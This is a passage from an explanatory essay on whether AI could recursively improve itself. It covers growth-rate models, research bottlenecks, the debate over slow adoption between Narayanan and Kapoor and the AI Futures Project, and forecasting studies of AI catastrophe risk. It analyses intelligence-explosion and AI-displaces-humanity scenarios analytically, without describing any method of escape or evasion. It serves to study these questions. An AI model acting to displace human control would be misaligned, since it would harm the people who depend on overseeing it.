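| Growth exponent | λ and β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 13.8 months | about 42 months | about 20 years |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
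| 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 10.4 months | about 3.4 months | just under 6 years |

The three loops are hard to tell apart at first, because the first and second doubling times differ by less than two months in every row. Even the fading loop multiplies efficiency about a thousandfold in 20 years. In this model, a fading loop never stops making progress, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

Yudkowsky's simulated chip engineers fit the same equation, with β = 0 (the work never gets harder) and λ = 1 (nobody duplicates effort), which gives an exponent of 2.

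The letter *r* has different meanings in these models. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Daniel Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, usually use it for the ratio λ/β. Both have a threshold at one, because the exponent is above one exactly when λ is larger than β. They differ away from that threshold, so an exponent of 1.2 in the table corresponds to a ratio of 1.5.

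The ratio also doesn't determine how sharply the loop accelerates. It is 2 both when λ is 1 and β is 0.5 and when λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, but the tenth doubling takes about 16 days in the first case and more than six months in the second.

In this model, AI researchers become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but no smarter. Ord therefore calls this a labour explosion and thinks of it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. But the model also assumes that research needs only labour, which makes acceleration look easier than it probably is.

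### Estimates of the return to research

The available estimates don't settle which side of the threshold AI research is on. Eth and Davidson, and separately Ege Erdil and colleagues, studied the history of software and AI algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies found that efficiency gains alone don't make further progress accelerate. Acceleration would need another loop, such as AI doing the research.

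In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) report estimates of the return for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability is above one, but the estimates range from below one to above it. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is at least hard to rule out, but warn that their data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

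If progress has been steady, a rougher method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort to get the return. Effort combines researchers and computing power, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is exactly one.

Their figure for effort is plausible, since staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. The figure for efficiency is much less certain. The table shows the return for each estimate they collect, assuming, as they do, that effort triples. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text.

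| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All of AI development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All of AI development | 2.1 |

The inputs have other problems. Company headcounts include many people who do no research, and estimates of the computing power behind models released since 2024 are uncertain. There are no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI that helps with research. The method also assumes steady growth, so it would stop working just when a strong loop began. For now, these numbers don't justify confidence that the return is above one or that it's below one.

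### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With an exponent above one, *A* reaches infinity on a definite date. In the last row of the table of doublings, this happens after about seven years and nine months. Ord shows that faster-than-exponential growth is guaranteed to reach infinity on a definite date only if the equation raises *A* to a fixed power.

Suppose instead that *A* improves at the rate *A* × log *A*. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one gets a little more done with more colleagues to learn from. The growth rate rises forever, but *A* is finite on every date.

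In general, if the speed of improvement is some function *f*(*A*), *A* reaches infinity in a finite time only if the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from its starting value to infinity is finite. Ord admits that few functions fall between ordinary exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity, and he would treat this point as a footnote if it stood alone.

The gap matters much more when he includes the *generation time*, the time one round of the loop takes, from a better AI system to the successor it helps build. Jones's equation assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, a better training method doesn't help with research until someone has used it to train a new model.

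If every round takes six months, there are only 20 rounds in ten years. Each round can make only a finite improvement, so *A* can't reach infinity in that time, even if each improvement is vastly larger than the last. The same is true if rounds get shorter but can never take less than some minimum time. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity on a definite date only if both of these conditions hold:

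- The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite time.
- The improvements, added together, come to infinity.

The size of each improvement therefore matters little to whether *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the total time is infinite, and *A* never reaches infinity even if every round multiplies it by 2^*A*. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and *A* reaches infinity within that time even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n*.

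For a more realistic case, suppose every round doubles *A*, the first round takes six months, and each later one is 10% shorter. The rounds add up to five years, at which point *A* is infinite. Now suppose no round can take less than a month. Rounds reach that length after about 50 months, when *A* has grown about 130,000-fold. After that, growth is steady again, with *A* doubling every month instead of every six months as at the start.

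Ord expects real loops to have a minimum length of this kind. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better pretraining method takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that is a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly. He finds it plausible that progress would go through four phases:

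1. Growth is exponential at the pace of human research.
2. The growth rate climbs as AI shortens each round.
3. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Progress levels off near some ceiling.

Extrapolating the trend works in phases 1 and 3 of this sequence but fails at the transitions between phases. A forecaster in phase 1 who expects steady growth would be right for years and then suddenly be much too cautious. One who extrapolates the acceleration in phase 2 would eventually predict far too much.

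Shrinking doubling times don't show that growth is heading for infinity either. If rounds always take six months and multiply *A* by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three, then to one and a half, but *A* is always finite. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which forecasters would need to tell these cases apart.

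Mikhail Burtsev's preprint *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of a round limits how fast the loop can go. Burtsev divides the boost that an improvement gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. When this ratio is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, like the neutrons in Fermi's reactor. If the ratio is 2 and a round takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can double at most once every six months, no matter how much research AI does in the meantime. In Jones's equation with AI labour, the ratio is λ/β.

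### Adding up the feedback paths

The models so far assume that AI does all of the research and that a given percentage gain in efficiency produces an equal percentage gain in labour. Cunningham and colleagues drop both assumptions. They trace every path by which algorithmic efficiency affects its own improvement. On the direct path, earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. On the other, more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with research.

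They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strengths of the links along a path multiply, and the paths add up. With human labour and computing power fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

(efficiency → improvement) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → improvement) > 1

The total has to be above one for the growth rate of *A* to rise, because that rate is the speed of improvement divided by *A*. If both rise by 1%, the growth rate stays the same. In Jones's equation, the direct path has strength 1 − β. If AI supplies all the labour, the other path has strength λ, and the total is 1 − β + λ, which is the growth exponent again.

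In an invented example, the direct path has strength 0.4. A 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up improvement by 1.4%. The path through capability therefore has strength 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, so the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If a shortage of another research input halves the effect of capability on the speed of improvement, the total falls to 0.75 and the loop fades.

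This condition depends on how much each gain in capability helps produce further gains, not on whether AI "does AI research". The total could be below one even if AI did nearly all of the research, or above one while people still did part of it. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the total below one at present. They also describe loops in which AI raises revenue and companies spend it on more chips, but those loops need growing computing power, which this condition holds fixed.

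### Shortages

A shortage weakens the loop most when nothing else can substitute for the scarce input. Suppose research effort is the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the computing power for experiments. If computing power is fixed, the growth exponent falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 + λ/2 − β, and the return to research must be above 2 for progress to accelerate. If researchers and computing power can't replace each other at all, additional AI researchers eventually contribute nothing.

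Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest going on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. One study of how well labour can replace experiments in AI research was inconclusive. More capable AI might ease the computing bottleneck by learning more from each experiment, but more copies of the same AI wouldn't have that effect.

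Human judgement could be a bottleneck if AI writes code and runs experiments but can't tell which experiments are worth running. As AI sped up the other work, human decisions would take up a growing share of the remaining time, and further speedups would help less and less. The evidence is mixed. In one large comparison, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly relative to human ones, but a study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

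Data could also run short. Some researchers think that most apparent improvements in algorithms have been improvements in data. Better filtering of pretraining data looks like a one-time gain, but AI could help design new tasks for later stages of training, which may partly relieve the shortage.

The biggest challenge to the idea of a self-improvement loop driven by software alone comes from data on training efficiency. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms help mainly when developers also build bigger models, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips may find many good ideas that they can't use.

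Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at *T*² until developers get more chips. They also offer a less pessimistic explanation, which is that developers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were planning to build large models. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have had good reason to look for other kinds. These explanations are hard to distinguish using the historical record, because training compute kept growing throughout.

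### Temporary spurts

A loop can also stay above the threshold for a while and then fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of its own training than others, so they think growth spurts are likely.

Suppose training has two parts, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the computing power that part needs reduces the total by a quarter, and halving it again saves only another eighth of the original total. Even if AI improved that part faster and faster until it needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double.

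A spurt also ends when an algorithm nears its best possible performance. If code already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster. A new architecture (the basic structure of a model) is harder to check.

AI might get much better at AI research without improving as much at anything else, because only the skills that help with AI research feed back into the loop. If those are mainly coding and optimisation, progress in algorithms, and perhaps in mathematics, could speed up while AI improves at its usual pace on tasks where success is harder to define. But an AI that was good only at optimisation could discover a much better way to learn, and the progress would then spread to other skills.

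Burtsev models the end of a spurt by giving each research approach a limit. As AI gets closer to the limit, research gets harder without bound, so the ratio eventually falls below one. A breakthrough can move the limit further away and start another spurt. The effects of a spurt can also outlast it:

| Burtsev's scenario | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 72 |
| Feedback that never crosses the threshold | about 53 |
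| Feedback that crosses it briefly and only just | about 12 |
| Very strong feedback | under half a year |

Burtsev chose the inputs to show different kinds of behaviour, so these durations aren't forecasts. They do show that a loop below the threshold can still save decades. Enough money and human effort can also produce rapid progress, so rapid progress doesn't prove that a loop is strong. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time.

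Measuring each company separately could also miss the crossing. Two companies might each have a ratio of 0.7, counting only the effect of their improvements on their own research. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers or shared tools, the combined ratio is 1.1. Together they would have a self-amplifying loop that neither would have alone.

### Thorstad's objections

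The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has adequately supported the growth rates that an intelligence explosion requires. He is addressing the strong claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He sets aside some weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. Much of his case therefore doesn't count against a loop that runs for a few years and then levels off.

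He first argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so people should consider it improbable until its defenders produce very strong evidence. That is sensible, but the starting probability depends on a historical record in which humans did all the research. Someone who accepts the exception argument can reasonably start with a higher probability, though they still need evidence to raise it much further.

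Thorstad next objects that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. He argues that AI systems doing research will face this difficulty too, because it comes from the problem and not from who works on it. Even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

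All of this is compatible with Jones's equation, which includes the decline as β. But the AI workforce also grows over the same rounds. The outcome depends on whether it grows fast enough to make up for the decline, and one of Thorstad's own examples suggests that it sometimes could. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, while chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years. The industry therefore needed about 18 times the effort, or just over four doublings, to get more than 21 doublings of capacity. That is a return to research of about five. If better chips had supplied all of that effort, progress would have accelerated dramatically, but they couldn't have, because much of the effort consisted of factories and equipment.

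Ord argues that bottlenecks limit the speed-up in the same way as the fixed physical work in the chip engineers' case. If a tenth of a process can't speed up, the whole gets at most ten times faster. This is a strong objection to growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but Ord points out that AI research at even ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year without an explosion.

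Thorstad also expects growth to run into physical limits. Chip factories already cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The argument depends on how far away the limits are, which neither Thorstad nor Ord claims to know. Ord lists several possible ceilings, from the limits of intelligence itself down to those of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. A loop could accelerate for a long time if the lowest of these is many orders of magnitude above current AI, but it may speed up only briefly if that ceiling is close.

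Thorstad's remaining objection is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Computing power would therefore have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

Part of this depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, which is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. As Ord explains, when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to suggest measures that show exponential growth, and these odds are one. He could fairly ask why better odds at chess should amount to more intelligence. But the labour model doesn't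 depend on the answer, because it only requires AI researchers to become cheaper to run.

Thorstad's criticisms of the hypothesis's best-known defenders are harder to answer. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad agrees that several of the improvements Bostrom describes could happen, such as training an AI on the entire Library of Congress. But he sees no reason why they would lead to superintelligence, since humanity already has that library and hasn't become superintelligent.

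The philosopher David Chalmers claims that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing important, even though the difference between them is fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

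Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad here, but it also counts against certainty that the loop will fade. Unless forecasters know the form of the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may be higher or lower outside that range. Ord would still treat a measured exponent above one as some evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below one as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether the exponent is rising and how much further developers can shorten the generation time.

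## Whether slow adoption holds back AI research inside laboratories

An improvement in AI speeds up research only after someone uses it. With earlier technologies, adoption often took decades because users had to reorganise their work to benefit much from the new machines. The laboratories that build AI can use an improvement as soon as it works, so AI research might speed up even if the rest of the economy changes slowly.

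### Forty years to electrify the factory

The best-known case of slow adoption is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened power stations in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

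The shape of the buildings caused much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Long shafts wasted power through friction, so owners stacked the machines on several floors. The buildings had to be sturdy enough to hold up the shafts. The shafts kept turning even if only a few machines were in use, and a repair in one department could stop the whole factory.

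At first, most owners fitted electric motors into this arrangement, using one motor to drive a shaft that served a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the belts and the tall building in place. The big gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, line up the machines in the order the work required, and repair or rearrange one section while the others kept running.

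Getting there took decades, partly because the old factories still worked and replacing them was seldom profitable. Fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, electrified sooner because they needed new factories anyway. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when regulated rates fell substantially relative to other prices. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design for the new system. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David found that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of the difference.

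For forty years, electricity changed factories slowly. This is good evidence of how long users take to reorganise their work, but much weaker evidence of how fast engineers can improve a technology, since they could design a better motor without waiting for anyone to rebuild a textile mill.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until its market was saturated. The dynamo's effect lasted longer because users kept finding new ways to work with it. The microscope made research itself more productive, and it could do so without being adopted outside laboratories. AI may resemble all three, but a self-improvement loop depends mainly on AI making research more productive, as the microscope did.

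### Four stages between a discovery and its effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread roughly as electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. It also splits adoption in two, because individuals can change their habits much sooner than institutions can change their rules.

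| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A large language model | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires slow experiments on people |
| Applications | A code editor with AI built in | Products must work reliably, and errors in the real world are costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users take time to learn |
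| Adaptation | Extremely personalised software | Organisations and laws have to change |

The limits are strictest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also mention a sepsis-prediction tool from the medical-records company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

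Slow adoption can hold back invention too, because some technologies improve only with use. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because developers had to expand driving conditions gradually to keep people safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI needs new knowledge about people or organisations, since getting it may require drug trials or experiments with economic policy.

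The claim that slow adoption holds back AI research inside laboratories is the part of their argument that could apply to recursive self-improvement. Much of the rest doesn't, as they acknowledge. Their case for slow effects holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think AI does good or harm mainly once people deploy it. Their claim that courts and hospitals use old statistical methods could remain true even if a laboratory ran a fast self-improvement loop for years.

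Narayanan and Kapoor have separate doubts about the methods stage. The number of AI papers was doubling in under two years, but they don't think it's clear that progress has kept up. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and have since spent most of a decade on a single architecture, the transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied over a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They allow that AI might help with this, but they expect AI research to be automated gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins.

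### The AI Futures Project's reply

Two weeks before the essay came out, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It first argues that they looked at the most cautious institutions, when the fastest adopters will determine the pace of change. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, while a doctor can just open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

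Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish *deployment*, which gives people access to a new capability, from *diffusion*, which depends on how much people use it and for what. For example, a widely cited survey of doctors counted transcribing dictated notes as AI use. Only 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day.

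The two sides are mostly measuring different things. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. That's true, but it doesn't show that most firms had reorganised anything, and the history of the dynamo suggests that reorganising is the slow part of adoption.

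The AI Futures Project's argument about AI laboratories is much stronger. The reasons hospitals adopt AI slowly hardly apply to laboratories, because they face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using their latest models immediately.

The group adds that a laboratory with superintelligence can use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. This may well be true, but it can't be a reason to expect the loop to reach superintelligence, because it applies only after the loop has done so.

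On the self-driving example, the AI Futures Project points out that a teenager needs only a few months of occasional practice to learn to drive, and that some learn within about twenty hours. It concludes that road testing has taken decades because current AI needs so much data, and it sees no reason why future AI couldn't learn from as little data as a person does, or less. In the comments under its post, a reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles suspected that learners already have most of the necessary skills when they start. The reply was that an AI that had already learned many other tasks might have the same advantage.

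This answer works well when the obstacle is the amount of data, but less well when the data don't exist yet. A drug trial has to last long enough for the drug to work, however little data the researchers need from each patient. This problem affects AI research less than medicine, because the usual experiment in AI is to train a model on a computer and test it.

The AI Futures Project considers herding a real risk but doesn't think it has slowed AI so far. In the comments, it cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles roughly every year. On this view, dismissing AI research as stagnant because everyone uses transformers is like dismissing bullet trains because they still have round wheels. The estimate measures results instead of papers, so it answers the point about volume, but it can't show whether the field would have advanced faster with more variety.

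### What the two sides still dispute

The AI Futures Project calls self-improvement the "key point of disagreement", but Narayanan and Kapoor don't. They explain in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that they barely discussed it because they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence. They think there are external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI, and that an AI can't remove these by improving its own design.

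A bottleneck in deployment delays the effects of a better model, but only a bottleneck in building slows the self-improvement loop directly, because it delays the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out the views both teams share. They define *strong AGI* as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, only faster and more cheaply. They agree that until strong AGI exists, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so research will speed up but not dramatically. They also agree that if strong AGI were built and deployed within ten years, AI would no longer be a normal technology.

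Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo and his colleagues over whether a laboratory can build such a system on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor think that would take a long feedback loop with the real world, and they expect a shortage of real-world data to hold back self-improvement. Like Christiano, Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to stay continuous, but they expect it to accelerate dramatically once AI has fully automated AI research. The dispute is about how much a laboratory can learn without data from the outside world, so figures on how many lawyers use chatbots are almost irrelevant to it.

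### Narrow and broad capability

Adoption inside the laboratories has been quick. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short snippets of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then handing whole files to coding agents, which by the company's own count now write most of its code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less to grow that much, and heavy use doesn't prove that research got faster. Still, the change took months and didn't require a new building.

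Cunningham and colleagues explain how AI self-improvement could continue with hardly any outside users. They divide AI's abilities into *narrow capability*, which helps to improve algorithms, and *broad capability*, which is useful in the wider economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms doesn't include broad capability, so AI could become extremely good at optimising code while remaining mediocre at accounting.

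Whether the accountant also improves depends on how much algorithmic progress carries over to broad capability. The condition for broad capability to accelerate has an additional term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity. It measures how the carry-over changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the feedback paths add up to 1.1, so that algorithmic progress accelerates, but each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the carry-over by 0.2%. The total for broad capability is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 7%, while the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 7%.

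Carry-over could weaken if making models bigger let them surpass people at improving algorithms but not at other practical work, for which there is less data. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a narrow acceleration and still expect strong AGI to need decades of contact with the world, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on the narrow gains turning into broad ones. The most obvious way for that to happen is through better data efficiency. If AI researchers discovered how to make a model learn a job from ten examples, the laboratory would need far less data from outside, but a cheaper way to train the same models would not reduce that need.

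Field data may matter more for some skills than for others. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that self-driving cars needed field trials to gather data to train the next generation of software. A laboratory can find out whether a new training method works on a coding test without field trials, but it probably needs them to find out whether its AI can run a warehouse. Slow adoption would therefore hold back broad capability more than narrow capability, and would do little to stop a self-improvement loop that runs on coding and experiments.

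### Customers pay for the chips

A laboratory also depends on the outside world for money. Better AI brings in more money, which buys the chips and data to make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. It can run through the whole economy or through a single company's revenue, and they think it is clearly already happening at the company level. The loop depends on customers finding AI useful enough to pay for.

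With this loop included, three channels contribute to self-sustaining acceleration:

- **Algorithms.** Better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find better algorithms.
- **Training.** More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more data and training compute, and these make AI more capable.
- **Research compute.** The same money also pays for more experiments and for running more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms.

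Slow adoption weakens the last two channels. In a hypothetical case, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, a 1% gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.7%, and the direct path from efficiency to further improvement has a strength of 0.4. With a fixed stock of chips, this loop fades because the strength of the algorithm channel is 0.5 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.58, which is below the threshold of one.

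Now suppose the company spends a constant share of its revenue on chips. Suppose also that 1% more training compute makes AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more research compute speeds up improvement by 0.5%. The result depends on how much revenue rises when AI improves. The table leaves out the effect of data.

| Channel | Revenue rises 0.5% for each 1% gain in capability | Revenue rises 0.25% for each 1% gain in capability |
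|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Training | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Research compute | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.04 | 0.81 |

The loop accelerates if customers adopt new models quickly and fades if they adopt them slowly, even though the laboratory's own researchers use every new model on the day it's ready. If the algorithm channel were above one by itself, slow adoption couldn't stop the acceleration. Slow adoption can therefore determine whether a loop that needs more chips accelerates, but a loop that runs entirely on better software could accelerate without customers.

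AI companies fund much of their spending with outside money, so a laboratory can buy chips years before its customers have paid for them, as long as investors expect the customers to come. If adoption disappointed investors, they could suddenly stop funding the laboratories.

The economic loop also runs more slowly than the software loop because it requires building data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore do affect research inside laboratories, through the supply of computing power.

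### Adoption and output in ordinary firms

Most ordinary firms seem to have got little out of AI so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Factory owners who simply attached electric motors to their old drive shafts also gained little at first.

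The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses counts the firms that use AI, which can make adoption look further along than it is because a firm can count as a user after very light use. If the share of firms rose from 18% to 22% in eight months and kept rising at that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. Electric motors took about two decades to go from 5% to half of factory power, but that figure measured how much work the motors did, not how many factories had one.

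So far, the executives' answers support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. But the answers are weak evidence about whether the economic loop is running, because the laboratories need revenue, and a fairly small number of heavy users can supply a lot of it. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, even though most of the executives saw no effect on their own firms.

A bottleneck inside a firm is a different problem from slow adoption. Suppose AI makes a software company's coding three times as fast, but coding was only 40% of the work on each release, and testing and deciding what to build take as long as before. The company can then put out about 36% more releases, since

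1 / (0.6 + 0.4/3) ≈ 1.36.

Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only about 67% until AI could also do some of the other work.

An AI laboratory has the same problem if its models write code quickly but its experiments take as long as before. Faster adoption wouldn't help, because its researchers are already using the models.

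## What forecasters on each side predicted, and how they have fared

Nobody has settled how strong the bottlenecks are, but some people have made numerical forecasts. The most detailed come from a study in which 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI spent two months trying to work out why. Some forecasts from a related tournament can now be compared with what happened, which shows who has been closer so far.

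### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included experts on particular threats and *superforecasters*, generalists who had answered short-term questions very accurately in forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly engaged with the arguments that AI is dangerous.

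*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a second attempt in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants (AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject), whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Because the institute picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general.

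Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum, and every two weeks had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

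The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously that spring, just after GPT-4 came out. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later reported the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

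Rosenberg and colleagues don't think misunderstanding explains the result, since each side could state most of the other's best arguments. But one reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics summarised the concerned group's arguments, they left out the first one on that group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

The institute designed the study to measure the risk of catastrophe, not how quickly people expected AI to change the world, but the pace of change emerged as one source of disagreement. The groups also disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. Somebody could expect very rapid progress and still give a tiny chance of catastrophe, so the headline numbers are weak evidence of the pace people expected, and the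 answers to some of the side questions are better evidence.

### Powerful AI this century, then a long wait

One side question was about "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Another question asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

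The typical sceptic therefore thought that AI would very probably beat people at nearly all mental work this century, but that people would stay in charge for centuries afterwards. The sceptics gave Rosenberg and colleagues several reasons:

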